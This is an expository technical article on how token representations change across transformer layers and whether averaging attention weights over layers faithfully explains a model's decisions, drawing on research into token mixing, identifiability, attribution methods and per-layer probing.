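# Token representations across transformer layers, and averaging attention over layers to explain a model's decisions

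## Layers, attention weights and token attribution

A transformer is a neural network that represents each word of a text as a vector and revises those vectors in a stack of layers, the last of which produces a prediction. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most language models since have used some version of it. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information between words. This also produces a table of attention weights, which show the share of information each word received from every other word.

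People who want to know why a model gave a particular output have often turned to attention weights. The model already computes these weights, and they seem to show which words mattered. But every layer has its own weights, usually several sets of them, while an explanation needs one score per word. The most common solution is to average over the layers. How useful that average is depends on how the layers work and on how we can tell a good explanation from a bad one.

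### One sentence through the stack

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In the example "The film was not dull", we treat each of the five words as one token. The model looks up a learned vector, called an embedding, for each token. The original transformer adds a second vector that encodes position, since nothing else in its design represents word order. The model then holds one vector per token position, and the vector at a position after a given layer is that position's hidden state. Hidden states have the same length at every layer. That length is 512 numbers in the original base model and, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), 4,096 in the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.

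Attention comes first in each layer. The layer multiplies every hidden state by three learned matrices, which gives each position a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what a position is looking for, the key what other positions can match it on, and the value what it passes along if they do. To update position $i$, the layer takes the dot product of its query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of each position $j$, divides by $\sqrt{d_k}$ (where $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors), and applies the softmax, a function that exponentiates each number and divides by the total:

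$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

In matrix form this is $\text{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d_k})\,V$. The number $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and the table of all of them is the attention map. (The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ is there because dot products of long vectors get large. If the components are independent with variance 1, the dot product has variance $d_k$, and a softmax over very large numbers puts nearly everything on one position and leaves training with tiny gradients.)

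The denominator is the sum of the numerators for the same $i$, so each row of the map sums to 1 whatever the scores are. Suppose "dull" has scaled scores of 0, 1, 0, 2 and 1 against the five words. The exponentials are 1, 2.72, 1, 7.39 and 2.72, which total 14.83. The weights are therefore 0.07, 0.18, 0.07, 0.50 and 0.18, with half the weight on "not". Columns need not sum to 1. A five-token map has a total weight of 5, and most of it could be in one token's column.

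A layer runs several of these computations in parallel. Each one, called a head, has its own matrices and its own attention map. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads with vectors of length 64, arguing that a single head would have to average different relationships between words. The layer joins the heads' outputs and multiplies the result by one more matrix to produce a vector of the full length.

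The second half of the layer is a feed-forward block, which in the original design is $\text{FFN}(x) = \max(0, xW_1 + b_1)W_2 + b_2$. It transforms each position separately, so positions exchange information only through attention. This is the main reason to hope that attention maps can help explain a model's decisions.

Neither half replaces the hidden state. Each adds its output to what was already there, and the path that carries the old vector forward is the residual connection. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) gives the update for a current model in two lines, here with $h$ for the hidden states:

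$$h_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + \text{Attn}\big(\text{norm}(h^{(l-1)})\big), \qquad h^{(l)} = h_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} + \text{FFN}\big(\text{norm}(h_{\text{mid}}^{(l)})\big)$$

"Norm" is normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size so that training stays stable. The 2017 model normalised after each addition, while modern models normalise before each block, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. With the newer order, the hidden state at the top is the sum of the embedding, every attention output and every feed-forward output. So an attention map describes only part of what goes into a new hidden state, and it omits the copy that travels along the residual connection.

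To predict a word, the model normalises the top hidden state and multiplies it by a matrix with one column per vocabulary entry. That gives a raw score, or logit, for each entry, and a final softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

### Encoders and decoders

The hidden state used for prediction depends on the kind of transformer. In an encoder, every position can attend to every other. The best-known example is BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), which puts a special token, [CLS], at the front of every input. For classification, a small output layer takes only the final hidden state of [CLS] as input. BERT also adds a separator, [SEP], so the example sentence becomes seven tokens, and a sentiment classifier uses the final vector of only one of them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites work by Behrendt and colleagues showing that other tokens and intermediate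 layers hold useful information that the [CLS] vector lacks.

A decoder such as GPT or Llama predicts the next token from the hidden state at the last position. Given "The film was not", it might produce "dull". No position may attend to a later one, because during training the model could then read the token it is learning to predict. To prevent this, the model sets the scores for later positions to $-\infty$ before the softmax, and since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, their weights are 0. Each row of weights still sums to 1 over the remaining positions. The first token can attend only to itself, so its weight on itself is always 1.

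In both designs, only one row of each attention map in the top layer, the [CLS] row or the last row, can affect the prediction, because the model doesn't use the top layer's outputs at other positions. In lower layers, every row that feeds into later layers can affect the prediction.

### A thousand maps and one score per token

*The ATOM Report* (2026) lists Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the most downloaded open model of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with 152.4 million downloads. It has 32 layers of 32 heads, so a single input produces 1,024 attention maps. The heads share keys and values in groups, but each has its own queries and therefore its own map. On an input of 1,000 tokens, each map has a million cells, about half of them empty because tokens cannot attend to later positions. That leaves about 500 million weights across all the maps, which must be reduced to 1,000 scores, one per token,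 to explain a decision. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has 5,120 maps, the 405-billion version has 16,128, and BERT's base model, with 12 layers of 12 heads, has 144.

The reduction requires choosing how to combine heads and layers, and which rows or columns to read. Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas (2022) catalogued the options for text classifiers in *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision*. They considered taking the mean or product of the heads, or selecting a single head, and did the same for layers. From the resulting map, they read the [CLS] row (the attention [CLS] gives), the [CLS] column (the attention it receives), or the mean or maximum of each column. With $H$ heads and $M$ layers, there are $(2+H)(2+M)\times 4$ possible explanations of one decision, which comes to 784 for BERT base and 4,624 for a model with 32 heads and 32 layers.

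Another common option is to take the maximum over heads, which can reverse the ranking given by the mean. Suppose one head gives "not" a weight of 0.70 and "film" 0.25, while a second gives them 0.10 and 0.60. The mean ranks "film" higher, 0.425 to 0.40, but the maximum ranks "not" higher, 0.70 to 0.60. Which is better depends on whether a token matters because many heads attend to it a little or because one head attends to it a lot, and the weights alone don't show which is the case.

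An equal average gives every head the same weight, although heads differ a great deal in practice. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) asked the model Phi-3.5-mini for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal in a match report. One head in layer 19 put high weight on the three distances that the answer went on to mention, while heads in layers 6 and 25 put it on apparently unrelated parts of the text.

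A decoder produces a response one token at a time, each from its own row of attention weights, so long responses require another step. Cohen-Wang and colleagues average the weights over the tokens of the response. To score sentences rather than tokens, they also sum over the tokens of each sentence.

The two most common reductions are the layer average, which takes the mean over heads and then over layers, and attention rollout, which multiplies the layers' attention maps together after accounting for the residual connection.

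### What the scores are supposed to match

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) defines token attribution as a score for each input position that measures how much its token contributed to a single prediction. The scores are signed if the method can distinguish tokens that pushed the prediction up from tokens that pushed it down. Attention weights can't make this distinction because the softmax only returns positive numbers. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) compared seven scoring methods on one sentence given to a sentiment classifier. All seven marked "questionable" as highly significant, but only two showed that it counted against a positive verdict, and neither of those used attention weights. The mean and the maximum of the attention weights over heads both ranked "popular" first, unlike the other five methods.

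The usual standard for judging disagreements like this is faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. A heat map that highlights "not" and "dull" is plausible to anyone who reads English, but it is unfaithful if the classifier predicts "positive" whenever the input contains the word "film". Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement. They also argue that faithfulness should be measured by degree, because any explanation simpler than the model will fail on some input.

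In practice most tests rely on ablation: remove part of the input and see what happens to the output. The simplest form is leave-one-out, which removes one token at a time. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measure the effect as a change in log-odds, which for a choice between two answers is

$$\ell(x) = \log P(\text{positive}) - \log P(\text{negative}), \qquad \Delta\ell_i = \ell(x) - \ell(x \text{ without token } i)$$

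Suppose the classifier gives "The film was not dull" a probability of 0.80 of being positive, so $\ell = \log 4 = 1.39$. Without "not", the probability falls to 0.05 and $\ell$ to −2.94, so "not" scores 4.33. The table gives invented figures for all five words, next to the [CLS] row of a reduced attention map. The remaining 0.10 of that row goes to the special tokens.

| Token removed | P(positive) afterwards | Leave-one-out score | Attention score |
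|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.79 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| film | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| was | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| not | 0.05 | 4.33 | 0.25 |
| dull | 0.35 | 2.01 | 0.20 |

"Dull" is a negative word, but it gets a positive score here because "The film was not" reads as more negative than the full sentence. The scores also cannot simply be added. If removing both words leaves a probability of 0.55, the joint effect is 1.19, while the separate scores sum to 6.34. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that tests of this kind assume independent contributions, an assumption that negation easily breaks. Chlenski and colleagues also worry that, in their own method, a sentence with a word removed may be unlike anything the model saw in training, and that this may account for part of the change in the model's output. Replacing the missing word with a neutral token does not fully solve this problem, since the score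 then depends on which token is used.

Leave-one-out also requires a fresh run of the model for every token. The input gradient, the slope of the output with respect to a token's embedding, is a reference that takes less compute. It is a vector, so it too must be reduced to one number, and Ferrando and colleagues describe two standard ways to do this. One takes the vector's length, which measures how sensitive the output is to that token. The other, gradient × input, takes the vector's dot product with the embedding and so keeps a sign.

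An example with two-number embeddings shows the difference. Let "not" have the embedding (1, −2) and the gradient (0.6, −0.8), and "dull" the embedding (2, 1) and the gradient (−0.9, 1.2). "Dull" ranks higher by gradient length, 1.5 to 1.0, but "not" ranks higher by gradient × input, 2.2 to −0.6. Gradients can also mislead because of saturation. Where the output has levelled off, a tiny change to a token has no effect, even though deleting the token would change the answer. Neither measure is therefore ground truth. Ablation is closer to what most people mean by influence, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues define influence as the effect of removal.

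Most comparisons of token scores use Spearman's rank correlation or the squared Pearson correlation, r². Spearman's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores agree on the order of the tokens, with 1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse and about 0 for no relation. r² is the fraction of the variation in one set that a straight-line fit on the other accounts for. In the table above, attention and leave-one-out have a rank correlation of 0.6 but an r² of only 0.21, because the attention weights put the tokens in roughly the right order but don't show how far "not" stands out from the rest.

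The same r² can compare two ways of reducing the attention maps. On yes/no reading questions, Chlenski and colleagues found r² values of 0.67 to 0.96 between mean and maximum attention. The values between rollout and either of these were never above 0.054, although all three methods start from the same maps.

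## What becomes of a token's identity as layers mix

An attention weight in the first layer links two input tokens, because that layer's inputs are the tokens' embeddings. A weight in layer 20 links two hidden states that have gone through 19 layers, each of which mixed in information from other positions. If layer 20 gives a weight of 0.4 to the fifth position, that weight applies to the hidden state there, and the original token may account for only a small part of that state.

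Even one layer mixes other words into a token's hidden state. In the earlier example, the attention weights from "dull" to the five words of "The film was not dull" were 0.07, 0.18, 0.07, 0.50 and 0.18. Suppose that attention and the residual connection each supply half of the new hidden state. The state at "dull" is then 59% "dull", 25% "not", 9% "film" and 7% the other two words. If the second-layer attention weight from [CLS] to this state is 0.8, the map shows 0.8 for "dull", but only 0.47 comes from the word "dull" itself, and 0.20 comes from "not".

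In real layers, value matrices and feed-forward blocks also transform the vectors, so tokens do not mix in such simple percentages. A token's share of a hidden state therefore depends on how it is measured, and two measurements of BERT give very different figures.

### Recovering a token from its hidden state

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested whether the original token can still be identified from the hidden state at its position. They ran BERT-base on 408 examples from a paraphrase dataset, 21,723 tokens in total. For each layer, they trained a linear map from the hidden state at a position to the input embedding at the same position. They counted a token as identified if the map's output was closer to that token's embedding than to any other embedding in the same input. Measuring closeness by the angle between vectors, they could identify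 93% of tokens in the last layer.

Comparing each hidden state directly with the input embeddings, which requires no training, identified tokens well up to about layer 4, after which the success rate fell steadily. A map trained on layer 12 still identified 94% of tokens there, and generally did even better on earlier layers, so most of the identity information survives to the top in a form that direct comparison misses. A map trained on layer 1 identified fewer than 70% of tokens in layers 11 and 12, so that form also changes along the way.

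The test is fairly easy, though. Inputs averaged 58 tokens, so the map had to pick from about 58 candidates rather than the roughly 30,000 entries in BERT's vocabulary. The target embedding also included the position vector, so a state that had kept its position but lost its word could still pass. Brunner and colleagues doubt that this explains much, since earlier work had found that BERT discards most positional information after layer 3.

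### How much of a state comes from other tokens

Identifying a token doesn't tell us how much of the hidden state it accounts for. To measure that, Brunner and colleagues used gradients. They asked how strongly the state $h_j^{(l)}$ at position $j$ after layer $l$ responds to a small change in each input embedding $x_i$, and divided by the total over all tokens:

$$\text{share}_{ij}^{(l)} = \frac{\lVert \partial h_j^{(l)} / \partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial h_j^{(l)} / \partial x_k \rVert}$$

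This method, called Hidden Token Attribution, works like the input gradients used to explain predictions, except that it takes the gradient of a hidden state instead of the model's output.

| After layer | Median share of a position's own token | Positions where another token has a larger share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

By this measure, other tokens account for more than two thirds of a typical hidden state after a single layer. The token's own input still contributes much more than the 1.7% it would under an equal split among 58 tokens. Most of the rest comes from nearby tokens, though distant ones contribute more in the later layers. [CLS] is an exception, since it draws mainly on the tokens around the first [SEP], where the two sentences of an input meet. Brunner and colleagues attribute this to BERT's training, which included judging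 whether one sentence followed another.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, arrived at a much lower figure for mixing within a layer. They took the attention block, meaning attention plus the residual connection and the normalisation that follows, and split its output exactly into one vector per input position. The split works because each step is a sum or can be applied to the parts of a sum. Normalisation looks like an obstacle, since it divides by the standard deviation of the whole vector, but once that number is known, dividing each part by it gives the same total. Writing $f_m$ for the value and output matrices of head $m$, and $g$ for the normalisation of one part, the new state is

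$$\tilde h_i = \underbrace{\sum_{j \neq i} g\Big(\sum_m a^{(m)}_{ij} f_m(h_j)\Big)}_{c_i \text{: other positions}} + \underbrace{g\Big(\sum_m a^{(m)}_{ii} f_m(h_i)\Big) + g(h_i)}_{s_i \text{: own position}} + \beta$$

where $\beta$ is a learned constant. The mixing ratio compares the lengths of the two parts:

$$r_i = \frac{\lVert c_i \rVert}{\lVert c_i \rVert + \lVert s_i \rVert}$$

A ratio of 0 means the block's output at a position came entirely from that position, and a ratio of 1 means it came entirely from other positions. Kobayashi and colleagues computed the ratio on 992 Wikipedia passages for BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, a later encoder of the same design. They also computed simpler versions that leave out parts of the block.

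| What the calculation includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Attention weights, and a residual connection assumed to count equally | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Attention vectors only | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention vectors and the actual residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Attention vectors, residual connection and normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

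Less than a fifth of a new state in the block comes from other positions, although someone who looked only at the attention map would conclude that nearly all of it does. Attention rollout assumes an equal split, as did the example with "dull", and this overstates mixing by a factor of about two and a half.

The main reason is that attention outputs are short vectors compared with the states they are added to. In BERT-base, the value and output matrices together shrink a typical vector to about 0.88 of its length, and heads often give their largest weights to frequent tokens whose transformed vectors are short. Normalisation then shifts the balance slightly further towards the residual connection. The ratio ranges from 1.3% to 61.3% in BERT-base. It tends to fall with depth and is higher in small models, at 37% in BERT-tiny against 15% in BERT-large. It also rises where context matters most.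 In the middle and later layers, it is 19–30% for [MASK], the placeholder for a missing word that BERT must predict, compared with 15–20% overall.

Small amounts of mixing add up over many layers. If each of 12 blocks kept 81% of a position's own content, only about 8% of the original would remain after the last one. This is close to the 10.7% that Brunner and colleagues measured. The estimate leaves out the feed-forward blocks, which Kobayashi and colleagues did not analyse, and any of the token's content that returns from other positions. The agreement is also partly luck, because the two methods give very different figures after one layer.

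Much of that gap probably comes from how the two methods add up contributions. Brunner and colleagues sum the lengths of the tokens' contributions. Kobayashi and colleagues sum the vectors before taking the length, so contributions that point in different directions partly cancel. Suppose a position's own contribution has length 25 and each of 57 other tokens contributes a vector of length 1, all at right angles to one another. The other tokens' lengths sum to 57, so the position's own share is 25/82, or 30%, and the state looks mostly mixed. The sum of their vectors has a length of only $\sqrt{57} \approx 7.5$, so the position's own share is 77%, the mixing ratio is 23%, and the same state looks mostly preserved. Another difference is that Brunner and colleagues use gradients, which Kobayashi and colleagues criticize because a gradient shows how sensitive a state is to an input vector but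 doesn't account for how large that vector is.

### Why a mixed state can still identify its token

In the last layer of BERT, another token contributes more to the hidden state than the original token does at 30% of positions, but the linear map fails to recover the original at only 7%. So at least 23% of tokens can still be recovered from their hidden states even though another token contributes more. Brunner and colleagues did not think these results necessarily conflicted, but they left the relation between them open.

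A token's identity can make up a small part of a vector and still be easy to recover. For example, in a state of four numbers, (1, 0, 6, −8), the first two might encode the token and the last two context. The token part has length 1 and the context part length 10, so the token's share is about 9%. A linear map that keeps the first two numbers and drops the others still recovers the token perfectly. BERT-base has 768 numbers per state, and the directions that carry identity won't line up with single coordinates, but a trained map can find them. Low mixing per layer also helps. In *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) partly attribute tokens' recoverability to the small influence of attention relative to the residual connection.

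Whole prompts can be recovered from hidden states, as well as single tokens. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that in decoder-only transformers, different prompts almost surely lead to different hidden states at the last token. This makes it possible to reconstruct a prompt from the hidden states of one layer. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so one can try every vocabulary entry until the state matches, then do the same for the second position with the first token fixed, and so on. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) used a gradient-based search on the last-layer states of GPT-2 to recover 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly, and 97.5% when the search considered more candidates.

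Given these results, the fact that a word can be recovered from a position's hidden state is weak evidence that attention to that position is attention to that word. If the last state in a prompt almost always determines the whole prompt, then every word can in principle be recovered from a position that started as only one of them. That would not mean that attention to the last position is attention to every word equally.

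A fall in similarity to the original embedding is only weak evidence that a token has lost its identity. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) were studying how language models represent abstraction, for instance through attention between "Labradoodle" and "dog". They gave up on attention as evidence after finding that the cosine similarity between a token's hidden state and its original embedding had dropped substantially by mid-depth. They take this to mean that deeper states no longer correspond to individual tokens. But Brunner and colleagues' direct comparison also got worse from layer 4 onwards, while their trained map still identified nearly every token. A state can therefore move away from its embedding without losing the token's identity. Abdelhalim and colleagues also give no cosine values, so one can't compare the size of the drop with other work.

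### Reading a deep map as a map of the input

Using a deep layer's attention weights to explain a decision requires knowing how far they differ from the influence of the input tokens. In *Telling BERT's Full Story*, Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020) measured this difference by applying Hidden Token Attribution to the output of each attention head in BERT-base, on 1,800 examples of up to 64 tokens. They traced each output back to both the hidden states that entered the head and the model's input tokens.

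Attention weights closely matched the influence of the states each head receives, with a Pearson correlation above 0.85 for 90% of heads, so an attention map describes well what a head does with those states. The correlation with the influence of the input tokens was below 0.5 for most heads after four layers, and its median was below 0.25 in the last four layers. For a typical head in those last four layers, the attention map therefore accounts for at most about 6% of the variation in input influence (r²). A layer average gives those four layers a third of the total weight.

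The direction of attention shows how such a mismatch arises. Heads in BERT's early layers attend mostly to earlier words, and heads in later layers mostly to later words. The states at those later positions already contain information from earlier words, so the top layers can still receive that information even though their attention maps point mostly the other way. Pascual and colleagues found that the influence of the input was spread much more evenly in both directions than attention was.

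Heads that attend mainly to [SEP] are a similar case. Pascual and colleagues found that the state of [SEP] had accumulated general context from the whole input, and that a head attending to it was in effect gathering that context, even though its high weights look uninformative because [SEP] has no meaning of its own.

Brunner and colleagues explain [SEP] differently, based on another problem with attention maps. A head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, and different sets of weights can give the same sum. If three tokens have the one-number values 1, 2 and 3, then weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 give an output of 2, and so do weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The middle token looks least important under the first set and most important under the second. Brunner and colleagues proved that this is possible whenever an input has at least two more tokens than the head's value vectors have numbers.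 BERT's value vectors have 64 numbers. Llama-3.1-8B's have 128, so on an input of 1,000 tokens, the last token's weights can change in at least 871 independent directions without affecting a head's output.

The model computes one particular set of weights, so the map isn't arbitrary, but part of it may have no effect on the output. Brunner and colleagues subtracted that part and called the remainder effective attention. In BERT's middle layers, this removed the peak at [SEP]. Pascual and colleagues limited their inputs to 64 tokens to avoid this problem, which is one reason the two accounts differ. Another is that their attribution shares always sum to 1, even for a head that outputs almost nothing. The shares can show that what little a head takes from [SEP] is general context, but not that the amount matters.

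A deep layer's attention map can also look meaningful when it isn't, so looking sensible is not enough to judge it by. When Abdelhalim and colleagues shuffled the token embeddings, added noise to the scores that go into the softmax, or swapped positions, the attention maps still appeared linguistically structured. However, this part of the paper gives no numbers for the amount of noise or for how structured the maps were. Some patterns, such as attention to the previous word or to [SEP], depend mainly on position or on special tokens and would probably survive a shuffle of the words. Without figures, it is hard to know whether anything more specific survived.

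The rows of the attention map also become nearly alike in BERT's last layers. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (Yuan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) took each token's row of attention weights from the first head of every layer and projected the rows onto a plane. The rows differed clearly in the early layers, drew together in the later ones and formed a single cluster in the last. The paper plots only one head per layer and doesn't measure the distance between rows. Its results for hidden states also suggest that tokens become more alike. In BERT, ELECTRA and RoBERTa, the total variance across the tokens of a text was much smaller at the final output than in other layers. Variance also falls when vectors get shorter, so it isn't a pure measure of similarity.

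If all rows of a layer's attention matrix are the same, the [CLS] row contains nothing specific to [CLS] and only shows which positions every token attends to. Averaging over layers then adds this shared pattern to the token scores, whatever the model decided. Similar token states can still be identifiable, because a linear map can remove the large component they share and read the small differences that remain.

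### Larger decoders

Most of these figures come from BERT, which is trained partly to reconstruct its input. A decoder is trained to predict the next token, so its training puts less pressure on it to preserve the current one. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (Kim, 2026) describes each decoder state as both storing context for later positions and predicting the next token. It studies small models that use separate states for the two. The states used for storage kept information about the previous token through their final layer, while the states used for prediction lost it in the later layers as they built up the next-token distribution.

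In larger models, identity fades faster for some tokens than others. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained probes, small classifiers that test what information a hidden state contains, on every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. Each probe predicted the current token or a nearby one from the full vocabulary of 32,000 or 128,000 entries, which is much harder than choosing among the tokens of one input. For most tokens, the probes could still identify the current token well into the network. But at the last token of a name or of a word split into several tokens, accuracy for both the current and the preceding tokens dropped sharply in the early layers. Llama-2 splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", and Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model overwrites the final fragment with a representation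 of the whole word. If so, an attention weight on "astern" in a middle layer would be a weight on "northeastern".

*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) provides complementary evidence for this. When given text split into single characters, the models it covers rebuilt whole words internally. Depending on the model and dataset, between 51.1% and 96.8% of the normal word tokens could be read from the hidden states in the best layer, even though none of those tokens was in the input.

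In GPT-2 Medium, *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) finds a cosine of about −0.35 between the part of a hidden state that comes from the token and the part that comes from context, so context partly cancels the token's part. If the two parts were equally long, it would cancel about 35%. For Llama 3.2-1B, *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the entropy of hidden states, a measure of how much information they carry, at positions from the first token to the 1,024th. Entropy rises with the number of preceding tokens and then levels off. In deeper layers it levels off at a higher value and after more tokens, which suggests that their states draw on a longer stretch of text.

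Tokens that a reader would skip often hold the most context. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of each model to reconstruct the preceding text from the hidden states at a single position. Across OPT, Phi and Llama models, reconstruction worked best from determiners and punctuation and worst from nouns. The method combined the states of all layers, so the result doesn't show at which layer the context arrives.

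Deleting stop words and punctuation from test questions lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, from 43.0% to 35.1%. When GPT-4o deleted only what it classified as removable without changing the meaning, accuracy still fell to 40.3%. Part of the drop may come from the odd text that deletion leaves behind, which is also a problem for leave-one-out scores. But if commas and articles do store context, a high attention weight on a comma has at least two possible explanations. The head may be collecting the content of the preceding clause, or it may be placing weight where it has little effect.

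## What can be read from each layer, and what the model uses

Even if a clause can be reconstructed from the hidden state at a comma, the model may never retrieve it from there. Likewise, the model may not use everything that can be read from a whole layer. Probes, learned layer weights and the logit lens measure what can be read from a layer, while removing the layer measures how much the output depends on it. Their results often disagree, and none of these methods measures attention.

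### Training a probe on each layer

To find out whether layer 12 encodes sentiment, a researcher runs the model on labelled sentences, saves the hidden state $h^{(12)}$ at one position, and fits a small classifier to these vectors while the model stays fixed. Most probes are linear:

$$P(\text{positive}) = \sigma\big(w \cdot h^{(12)} + b\big)$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Repeating this for every layer shows how accuracy changes with depth.

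High accuracy means that the hidden states of positive and negative sentences differ in some consistent direction, but the cause of the difference may not be sentiment. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a part-of-speech probe that detects how common a word is instead. A probe can also memorise individual words. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed giving every word in the vocabulary a random label and training a second probe on those labels, which it can only learn by memorising words (described in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, 2026).

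The same paper cites a case from Voita and Titov (2020) in which probes on one layer scored 97.5% on the real task and 91.9% on the random one. Voita and Titov separated the two more clearly by counting the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states, including the bits needed to learn the probe. The real labels took 85 kilobits and the random ones 470, because the probe has to memorise the random labels, which takes more bits.

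Another check is to compare the probes with a classifier that sees only the text. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to predict which capabilities a request calls for. The probes got 94.0% of ordinary test requests right, but a classifier that only counted words got 83.3%. On 220 requests with misleading surface cues, the probes fell to 60.5% and the word-count classifier to 38.6%. So the hidden states hold information beyond vocabulary, though the probes relied on surface cues more than one would guess from their 94.0% accuracy.

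Early probing work placed surface features and vocabulary in BERT's lower layers, syntax in the middle layers, and meaning in the higher ones. Ulanovski, Blyachman and Bechler-Speicher (2026), in *Improving LLM Final Representations with Inter-Layer Geometry*, attribute this ordering to 2019 papers by Jawahar and colleagues and by Tenney and colleagues.

Later results make the order look less neat. Brunner and colleagues could still recover most words from BERT's top layer, so information about vocabulary doesn't disappear once the model represents meaning. Accuracy is also often nearly flat across many layers. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) probed a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model on 4,000 questions from the PopQA dataset. It measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. AUROC stayed within 0.01 of its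 maximum in Llama and Qwen, and within 0.03 in Gemma, from three eighths of the depth upward, so more than half of the layers were about as good as the best one.

### Why middle layers often beat the last

Most applications that use a model's hidden states take them from the last layer, but Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) found in *Layer by Layer* that some intermediate layer did better in nearly every task they tested. The absolute improvement was 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. They used each layer's hidden states to represent texts in 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, covering classification, clustering and reranking. The models were Pythia and Llama 3 (both decoders), BERT, LLM2Vec (a version of Llama 3 adapted to attend in both directions) and Mamba (which isn't a transformer).

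Skean and colleagues explain this by compression. They put the hidden states of a text's tokens in a matrix $Z$, one row per token, and compute the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $ZZ^\top$, which show how much the states spread out in each direction. The entropy of the text is then

$$S(Z) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

If four tokens have states of equal length at right angles to one another, each $p_i$ is 0.25 and the entropy is $\log 4 = 1.39$. If all four states point the same way, the entropy is 0. With shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94, about the same as for 2.6 equally important directions.

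In Pythia, entropy drops sharply in the middle layers, and it drops more in bigger models. Skean and colleagues argue that these layers discard low-level noise while keeping the content needed for other tasks, and that the last layer can become too specialised in the training task. They found a similar pattern in AIM, which predicts an image patch by patch as a decoder predicts text. Its entropy dipped and its accuracy peaked at intermediate layers, whereas accuracy in four other vision transformers rose all the way to the last layers.

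Compression can't be the whole explanation, though. BERT's entropy stays high throughout and Mamba's stays fairly flat, yet their intermediate layers also outperform the last one. The evidence linking entropy to task scores comes from the layers of a single model, Pythia-410M. It relies mainly on distance correlation, which runs from 0 to 1 and so doesn't show whether lower entropy goes with better or worse scores.

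The last layer's disadvantage also depends on the model and on how one reads the layer. Ulanovski and colleagues compared layers on five classification tasks. The best layer beat the last by about 15 points on average in Qwen3-8B, but by only 3.5 in Pythia-410M. When they trained a small neural network on the last layer, it beat the best layer's plain representation in 19 of 20 combinations of model and task. Much of the information that seemed missing from the last layer was therefore still there, but harder to read. However, the same network gave no consistent benefit on sentence similarity.

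### Learning how much weight each layer deserves

Instead of choosing one layer, one can train a probe on a weighted sum of all of them and learn the weights along with the probe:

$$\bar h = \sum_{l} \alpha_l\, h^{(l)}, \qquad \alpha = \text{softmax}(\theta)$$

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, used this to tell whether a model's answer came from its memory or from the prompt. Knowledge attribution, unlike token attribution, labels the whole answer. They built their examples from Wikipedia passages. If the model already had a name in memory, they deleted it from the passage, so the answer had to come from memory. Otherwise, they left it in.

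In Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, layers outside 10 to 24 received negligible weight. Brink and colleagues report an improvement over a last-layer probe of 7 to 11 points of F1, a score that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. But the scores they list show gains of about 5 to 10 points, depending on the model, the position and the type of probe. For Llama at the first generated token, for example, F1 rose from 0.841 to 0.919.

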